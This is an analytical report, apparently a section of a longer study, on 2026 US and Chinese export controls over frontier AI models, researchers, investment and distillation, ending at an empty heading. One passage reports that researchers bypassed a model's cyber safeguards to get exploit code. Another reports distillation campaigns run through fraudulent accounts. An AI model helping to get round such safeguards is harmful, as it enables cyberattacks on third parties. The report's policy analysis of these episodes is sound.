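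### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had tried before to control the export of software, which is easy to copy. Until 1996 it classified strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export only versions with weak keys. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days, using computers he could use through his work.

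Strong encryption software spread despite the rules. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. In 1994 the State Department allowed a cryptography textbook to be exported in print but refused permission to export a disk with the same source code.

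The courts did not fully settle whether governments can control intangible code, although Hoefer writes that the encryption lawsuits and the debates after them did. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, and held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The ruling lost its force when the full court agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court could decide. Companies could then sell most consumer encryption of any strength abroad after a review, and people could post source code online if they notified the government. BIS still regulates some encryption products.

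Once foreigners could get strong encryption software elsewhere, U.S. export controls on it mainly hurt American sellers. BIS addressed this problem in entry 4E091, at least on paper, by exempting closed models that a published model had overtaken. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all. The history of encryption supports their argument for published models, but closed models differ in several ways.

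A good programmer could write encryption software from a published description of the method, but nobody can work out a model's weights from a research paper, and training a similar model takes thousands of chips. Running one also takes hardware that governments can control, whereas the encryption program PGP worked on an ordinary home computer. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of twenty H200 chips.

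Encryption software also had no good equivalent of access to a running model. People who wanted encryption needed their own copy, because sending a secret to someone else's computer to be encrypted would expose it. Most users of frontier models never get a copy, so a government can still cut off their access after release.

The free-speech argument is also weaker for weights than for source code. Programmers read and discuss source code, which helped Bernstein, but nobody reads a file of weights that way. A model's answers, however, are mostly in ordinary language, so a limit on who may receive them could be harder to defend in court than a limit on the weights.

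### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

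The is-informed letter, signed by Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers. It could not reliably check users' nationality, and knowing their location would not have been enough, since a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle also counted as foreign. The EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

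On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

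Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Accounts differ on what remained restricted. S&P Global (2026) reported in mid-July that BIS had "partially reversed" the restriction, and National Law Review wrote that month that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. But Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic also said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had lifted the controls on both models.

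From 30 June, nobody needed an export licence under the letter to use either model. Mythos 5 was still hard to get because Anthropic had restricted it from the beginning. The company had restored access for a set of American organisations and was coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. A foreign partner still without access in July was waiting for the outcome of those talks rather than for a licence, so the change may have made little practical difference to it.

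The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the Amazon technique was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, but its evidence is specific, and the government has not published an equally detailed technical case. If Anthropic is right, the technique added very little to what an attacker could already do, and the letter makes sense only if a dangerous capability is enough to justify control.

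Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It promised government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models, quick reports of serious attempts to bypass its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The government got more say over future releases than it had on 9 June, which suggests that the letter worked as a bargaining tool, whatever its legal merits.

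### Whether a query is an export

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick warned of this risk in the letter, a copy of which Reuters saw.

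The second provision applies to a limited set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government's best answer is probably that an intelligence officer can easily open an account under a false name and nationality. That is a stronger reason to check users carefully than to cut off customers whose identity nobody doubts, such as a British bank.

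Mayer Brown also questions whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense, which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Commerce did not say what that other item was. It could have avoided part of this problem by using 4E091, which was still in the regulations. BIS had stopped enforcing the entry in May 2025 but had not rescinded it, contrary to what Harvard Law Review assumes. Commerce more likely chose not to use 4E091 because the entry covered weights, and Commerce wanted to stop people from using the models.

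The main objection is that a query to a model in the United States exports nothing. The foreign user gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS's earlier advice on rented computing and hosted software supports this. The rule for foreigners inside the United States applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

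Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into a transfer. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison helps the engineer in Seattle more than the user in Toronto, because sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. The better argument for the user in Toronto is that Anthropic sends no code. Distillation also takes a huge number of queries, so it would justify a limit on heavy use more easily than a ban on even a single query.

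Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which the model's answer is the export. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer may be controlled technology. This seems the most promising argument for the government, but it applies only to dangerous answers, and most people use Fable 5 for other things. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, so the argument would again depend on the disputed Amazon technique. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce restricted the models by name and did not mention particular outputs.

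The procedure was also disputed. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter telling Commerce that its action appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, faced similar questions in the House in July. He answered that the agency had not put the is-informed letter through interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

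Kessler's answer is stronger for section 744.22 than for section 4817. Congress built section 4817 around an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies, so a control imposed under it without that process is open to challenge. The answer is also a weak safeguard for a power that one department used to withdraw a product worldwide within hours.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably removed most of the reason for a court to rule on them. In the encryption cases, too, the government gave way before the courts had settled the limits of its power.

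### What the government can still control

With 4E091 gone, no published entry controls weights based on the computing power used to train them. BIS still has some power over weights that an American developer has kept closed. If they count as technology or software under the EAR, the developer may need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List or for a forbidden end use. BIS can also send another is-informed letter. A letter about sending weights abroad would have a much firmer legal basis than the June letter about answering queries.

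Mayer Brown suggests a more transparent option, the temporary classification 0Y521, which BIS uses for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS used it for software that trains neural networks to analyse aerial and satellite images. With a published entry, unlike a letter, every developer could see which capabilities make a licence necessary.

Models hosted abroad are also subject to the chip rules. If an American developer runs its model in a Malaysian data centre, section 744.24 may require a licence once restricted companies use more than 12 million TPP there. The US government can attach conditions about weights to a chip licence. According to National Law Review, the January 2026 policy on H200s for China requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them. This kind of control lasts only while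 the government can offer chips that the recipient wants.

For models that stay in the United States, the government now relies heavily on developers' cooperation. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary system in which developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary the system is after what happened to Anthropic. In July, Kessler suggested that it is not entirely voluntary, saying companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

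A second letter like the one of 12 June might also stay in force longer. Anthropic had to shut out Americans because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, and this gave American companies and agencies a strong reason to want the models back. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality could cut off only the foreigners. The restriction would then do less harm to the United States, so there would be less pressure to lift it.

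None of these tools apply to weights that are already public. BIS has also stopped applying section 734.9(l), which made models that foreigners trained on American chips subject to the EAR. BIS can send is-informed letters only about items subject to the EAR, so it can no longer rely on that section to send them about these models. The French company can now give its weights to its Polish partner without US approval, unless another rule applies, for instance because it built the model on controlled American software.

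## People, research knowledge and companies

In April 2023 three French researchers, one from Google DeepMind and two from Meta, founded Mistral in Paris. Five months later it released a language model that beat a Meta model nearly twice its size on standard tests. The founders knew how to prepare training data, which experiments were worth running and how to keep a large number of chips working together, so they didn't need to take any weights with them. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in Beijing the same year, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and done research at Google and Meta.

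Border officials can't inspect what an AI researcher knows. That knowledge also spreads through papers and published code, through the purchase of companies, and through a model's answers, which a competitor can use to train its own model. The US government has rules for several of these routes, but they cover little of what a researcher knows.

### Foreign staff and published research

Under the deemed-export rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, warns that technology employers often overlook this. BIS determines nationality by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Shanghai who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. U.S. permanent residents don't count as foreign.

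An employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee only if sending it to that person's country would also need one. Many processes for making advanced chips are on the control list. Methods for training language models mostly are not, so a laboratory can generally teach them to a Chinese employee without a licence. Even for advanced chips, BIS left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements it introduced in October 2022.

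The EAR don't cover published technology or technology that arises from "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The principle dates from a 1985 presidential directive. A university group that intends to publish a new training method can explain it to a Chinese student before it does so. A company that keeps the same method secret can't use the exemption, although it still needs a licence only if some control covers the method. As the leading developers publish less, BIS can control more of their knowledge.

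### The dispute over foreign employees

Before the June 2026 letter cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, according to a report in The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Companies objected, and the administration left the idea out of its executive order of 2 June.

Just Security proposes that laboratories adopt "technology control plans", which defence and chip companies have used for decades to decide what each employee can see. For most staff, the laboratory would only confirm their immigration status and check their names against government lists. Employees who query unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who can move the raw weights or disable a model's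 safeguards would face vetting closer to that for a security clearance. Laboratories would also record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because an unreleased model might generate controlled information.

Chinese citizens are the hardest case. Some licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable one covers China, which trains more of the leading foreign researchers than any other country. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while BIS decides. The separate rules on weapons technology are stricter and set a policy of denial for Chinese nationals, so a laboratory may have to keep them out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model. California law also complicates vetting. It entitles employees to request a copy of some background reports, which makes it hard for a company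 to check confidentially for foreign influence. Federal agencies could run those checks themselves, and a presidential memorandum in early June directed them to offer AI companies help with vetting.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers. A ban based on nationality would have stopped him, but it would also have excluded Chinese colleagues who stole nothing. He copied more than a thousand files, which access limits and good records are meant to catch regardless of an employee's nationality. Vetting and record-keeping can do little about an engineer who copies nothing but takes a job abroad and remembers how the work was done.

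### Whether exclusion would move development

Critics of a ban argue that it would drive development out of the country. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite a count by MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States had trained abroad. They also say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. Just Security cites a similar figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for leading AI researchers across the country in July 2023, but that figure includes anyone born or educated abroad. Just Security also notes that the companies publish no figures of their own.

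These numbers overstate how many people a ban would affect, because many foreign-born researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents. Nobody seems to have published the most important figure, the number of people at each laboratory who count as foreign nationals under export control rules.

In more recent data covering researchers worldwide, 38% of those who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Just Security also cites MacroPolo as finding that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That is hard to reconcile with MacroPolo's figures for 2022, when 47% of top researchers had studied in China and 28% were working there. If nearly all of those working in China had also studied there, only about two-fifths of the China-educated researchers could have been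 working outside China.

There is good evidence that companies move work abroad when they can't bring workers in. The economist Britta Glennon studied American multinationals after the government restricted H-1B visas for skilled workers, and estimated that they hired about 0.4 people abroad for every visa refused, mainly in China, India and Canada. A ban on foreigners' access to models would work differently. The June letter covered foreigners wherever they were, so Anthropic could not have solved the problem by moving its Chinese engineers to Toronto. An excluded researcher who wanted to continue frontier work would have to join a developer outside American control.

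Few developers outside the United States have enough chips to train frontier models, and most of those that come close are Chinese. In the short run, excluding researchers from American laboratories would therefore probably move researchers much more than frontier training. It would weaken American laboratories and help Chinese ones, which are short of computing power but could use it better with more experienced staff. Some researchers who returned to China might also find it difficult to leave again because of Beijing's restrictions on its AI specialists. A country such as France or Canada could gain skilled researchers from a ban, but it would need large clusters before they could build a frontier model there.

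### Americans who help foreign chipmakers

Besides regulating what foreigners learn in the United States through the deemed-export rules, the EAR restrict what Americans do elsewhere, under section 744.6. Since October 2022 a "US person" has needed a licence to supply or service equipment for a factory in China that makes advanced chips, even if the equipment contains nothing American. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. For processors, "advanced" means roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer.

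Within days of the rule being published, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of listed Chinese chip companies, and they had to consider whether they could keep their jobs. An executive could also change nationality. AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, listed its founder Gerald Yin as American for years, then as Chinese in its annual report for 2024.

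BIS narrowed the rule in October 2023 by exempting people who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries. The rule no longer stopped Americans at the Dutch company ASML from resuming work for Chinese customers, but it still restricted Americans at Chinese companies such as AMEC.

The rule covers work on chips but not on AI models, so an American may still take a job training language models in Beijing unless he or she knows that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is partly because Congress gave BIS power over Americans' activities mainly to restrict support for weapons and military intelligence. BIS applied that power to chip factories by arguing that advanced chips help to design weapons. It could make the same argument about large AI models, and it came close in May 2025 when it warned Americans about helping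 to train models for Chinese companies with military ties.

### Investment in Chinese developers

American investors often give a young company advice, contacts and credibility along with money. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposal published in October, refers to the "intangible benefits" that help such companies succeed. Since January 2025, Americans have had to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese AI developers, and the law forbids others. The rules cover buying shares, making some loans and setting up new businesses in China, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026).

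The existing AI rules turn on what a system is for and how much computing power its developer used to train it. The Treasury wants to abolish those distinctions:

| AI system the company develops | Rules since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequences | Prohibited | Prohibited |
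| Trained with more than 10²³ operations, or intended for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots | Notify the Treasury | Prohibited |
| Any other | Not covered | Prohibited |

DeepSeek's V3, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, falls between the two general thresholds. If V3 had been its largest model and the prohibited uses did not apply, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek and would only have had to notify the Treasury within thirty days of closing. The prohibition therefore did not cover the kind of company the government worried about. In the proposal, the Treasury accepts that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026).

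The proposal also covers companies that build products on other people's models, closing a gap that investors had noticed. In 2025 Benchmark, a Californian venture fund, led an investment in Manus, a company with Chinese founders whose AI agent runs on models from Anthropic and others. The Treasury reportedly asked about the deal, and the fund's lawyers had reasoned that Manus did not develop its own AI models. Under the proposal, a company counts as a developer if it "enhances or extends the capability" of somebody else's model, or if it makes self-driving cars or AI-controlled robots. National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* adds that giving strategic direction before production could be enough to count, which might bring in holding companies that do no technical work.

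The programme began under an executive order that any president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress gave it a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the statute did not immediately change the existing rules. The Act requires the Treasury to issue new rules by March 2027, and comments on its proposed rules are due on 7 December 2026. The thresholds in the table remain in force until the Treasury completes the new rules.

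Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* interprets the proposal as a sign that competition with China will put hard limits on President Trump's dealmaking. A flat ban is harder to trade away than a licence policy, and the statute makes the whole programme harder to cancel. But the Treasury itself chose the flat ban and could soften it before March.

The programme's effect is difficult to measure. The U.S. Treasury received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, covering both chips and AI, but nobody can count the deals that investors dropped. China's leading developers can also raise money at home. Americans may still invest in a French or Indian developer without close Chinese ties, so the rules do not directly prevent frontier work in such countries.

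### Distillation

A developer that can't hire a laboratory's staff or buy its shares may still be able to use its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train on them. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns. The developers it named included Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against people associated with Moonshot.

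The US government supported the companies. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning about the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six developers, judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, and called distillation the core of the developers' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

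Moonshot had said in July that its Kimi K3 model improved because of original changes to its architecture. Beijing called the American claims "unfounded accusations", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, and pointed out that developers everywhere use distillation. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to contain Chinese AI. Other critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its own model. The comparison with Thinking Machines is limited because Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic does not sell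 access to Chinese companies.

It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed. If each of the 200 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the total would be 200 billion, just over 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. But after this initial training, developers refine a model with far fewer and better examples. DeepSeek reported using about 1.5 million for V3, so 200 million exchanges is a very large collection for this purpose, even shared among several companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same distinction, expecting measures against distillation to slow intermediate releases and limits on computing power to slow the big training runs behind flagship models.

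The calculation makes it unlikely that distillation explains everything. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first view. It supports chip controls and argues that observers are wrong to take the progress of Chinese models as proof that those controls have failed. The companies' efforts to block distillation seem to have had an effect. People familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters in November that better safeguards had slowed both companies, and that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. These accounts are anonymous, but Chinese developers had little reason to invent them.

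So far, American companies have done most of the enforcement against distillation. Distillation isn't in itself illegal, though it can breach a company's terms of service. In July, US Commerce officials raised the issue in Chengdu with Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not listed any company over distillation.

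The Entity List may do little to deter distillation. BIS added Zhipu to it in January 2025 for other reasons, and the company is still among those accused of distilling American models. A listing restricts only items subject to the EAR, and the June letter to Anthropic did not resolve whether a model's answers count as such items.

### A laboratory abroad

After the Pentagon moved in early 2026 to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, some Europeans suggested that the company might move to Europe. A smaller step would be to open a second development site. Google already has one in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters and researchers help build the Gemini models. However, those researchers work for an American company, and most of its chips are American.

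Suppose a Californian laboratory opens a similar site in Paris. American employees are free to move there, and the laboratory can send its training code to France without a licence unless some part of it is on the control list. But the nationality rules still apply there. If a French team lets a Chinese colleague see controlled American technology, BIS treats this as a "deemed reexport" to China. This doesn't affect ordinary knowledge of how to train a model, but it could matter if the laboratory also designs its own chips.

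The laboratory can also send its weights to Paris now that BIS has abolished entry 4E091, though BIS could still stop the transfer with a letter. A model that the Paris team trained from scratch would be safer from such a letter. Using Nvidia chips no longer brings a model under the EAR, but starting from the California parent's weights or code might, and the legal risk grows with the amount reused.

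Moving the whole company would be much harder. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". He estimates that a single Amazon project will give Anthropic about a million chips, while all of the EU's public AI supercomputers together have roughly 57,000. A relocated company would also lose easy access to American investors just when it needed enormous sums. If a foreign buyer took it over, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could recommend that the president block the deal. If the company moved only its legal seat and its old shareholders kept at least 80% of it, American tax law would generally still treat it as American.

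Leicht doubts that the company could keep renting chips in the United States after leaving, and thinks the government could easily use export controls to cut it off. He is too confident about what the current rules allow, because section 744.24 does not cover a French company that rents chips in Virginia, though the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer way to restrict it. His view is more convincing as a prediction of what the government would do, because it had already threatened Anthropic's business without using export law.

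He therefore recommends that allied countries attract a sizeable minority of a laboratory's computing power and business, and leave its headquarters where they are. The host country would also have to let the laboratory train models there under rules at least as liberal as American ones, including those on copyright and data protection. Otherwise the laboratory might open a large office and a data centre in Europe but keep the training in California.

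## Controls applied by China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and other states

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds and memory that comes mostly from South Korea. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets inside lithography machines. Each of these governments can use its own laws to block a transfer that frontier AI depends on.

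### China's technology catalogue

China controls AI exports mainly through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. In 2020 Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The change gave Beijing a veto over the sale of the app's most valuable part. The deal that closed in January 2026 gave American-led investors most of the US business. Chinese officials had said its terms would include a licence to use the algorithm.

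On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the proposed bans, which include AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive class of data. For frontier developers the important entry is a restriction on the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and training methods. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model falls under it by meeting any one of these tests:

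- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety, training efficiency or volume of use.

The first number is the one BIS used in entry 4E091. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many operations. The second test already covers four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. It suits Chinese models, which are often very large but use only a small part of their parameters for each word, and so need relatively few operations to train. But a developer could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid but also harder to apply, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking body and leaderboards often disagree.

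The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the parameter test as applying to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. ChinaTalk and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), treat model size and training data as separate grounds for control. On their reading, a developer could need a licence to export a smaller model because of its training data, even if none of that data left China.

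The draft also restricts design technology for AI chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer. Chinese designers who use foreign foundries have to send their designs abroad, so MOFCOM has said these transfers could qualify for an automatic licence.

The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal on 3 December. One part, however, has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register with MOFCOM before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or let a foreign company take control of its owner. Registration is not a licence, and ChinaTalk finds no precedent for it in earlier revisions. It thinks officials are collecting information before they decide what to license.

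### Whether Beijing restricts open-weight releases

As of early December 2026, Beijing had not barred companies from publishing weights, but it had started to introduce a check before publication. Under the draft, how a large model is treated depends on how it reaches foreign users. The table follows MOFCOM's explanations, as reported in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) and by The Straits Times.

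| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website or programming interface | Not controlled |
| Servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| A foreign company's servers | An export that can need an ordinary licence |
| Publication of new weights | Possibly an automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Not controlled |

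China's draft controls model weights but not queries, which is nearly the reverse of what the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, when it stopped foreigners from querying two models. The draft is also stricter than the former US entry on weights, because BIS exempted all published models, while a Chinese developer may need some form of approval for the first release.

That approval may turn out to be a formality. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account assured companies that they could continue "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Registration had taken at most six days. But DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters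 at the time, so its experience is weak evidence of how MOFCOM would treat a larger one.

China has good reasons to keep model weights open. Its developers are short of computing power, and *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that publishing weights lets outsiders improve the models and Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares free weights to Huawei's sales of telecoms equipment, as a way to make other countries dependent on the products around them. Companies also reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would lose them users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

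Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) predicted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials would curb open releases only when security risks they could not mitigate outweighed these benefits. He pointed out that a country about six months behind the United States can wait to see what goes wrong there. In May, Chen Bing, a Chinese law professor, had proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic models, export controls and a security assessment for frontier models, and little or no open release for technology that bears on national security. The October draft is close to that scheme, but its middle tier is looser if the automatic licences are granted automatically in practice.

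Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have already reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba unveiled its latest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights. The timing suggests that the proposed ban had some influence, but Alibaba had also kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed earlier in the year, probably for commercial reasons.

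### Manus and the limits on people

China used its security review of foreign investment to block Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company backed by the American fund Benchmark. Manus had moved from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta bought it in December for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that in April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

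Beijing claimed jurisdiction over Manus, a Singaporean company, on the grounds that technology created by Chinese teams in China remained a Chinese asset (IBTimes UK, *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was mostly a warning, because a completed deal is hard to undo. Yet in August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some of the data users had generated since Meta's purchase (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Beijing's hold over the founders probably mattered more than its legal power over a company in Singapore.

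The registration rule of October 2026 covers changes of control, so MOFCOM now learns of such deals in advance. An entrepreneur who may want to sell to a foreign buyer has a reason to leave China before building anything valuable. According to IBTimes UK, Beijing has also begun to require approval for American investment in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, so the US and Chinese governments now both limit American funding of Chinese AI.

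China's restrictions on researchers are less formal. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Reports the following month said some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Beijing does not appear to have published a rule on who may travel, so the extent of these limits is hard to establish.

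### Rare earths and the truce

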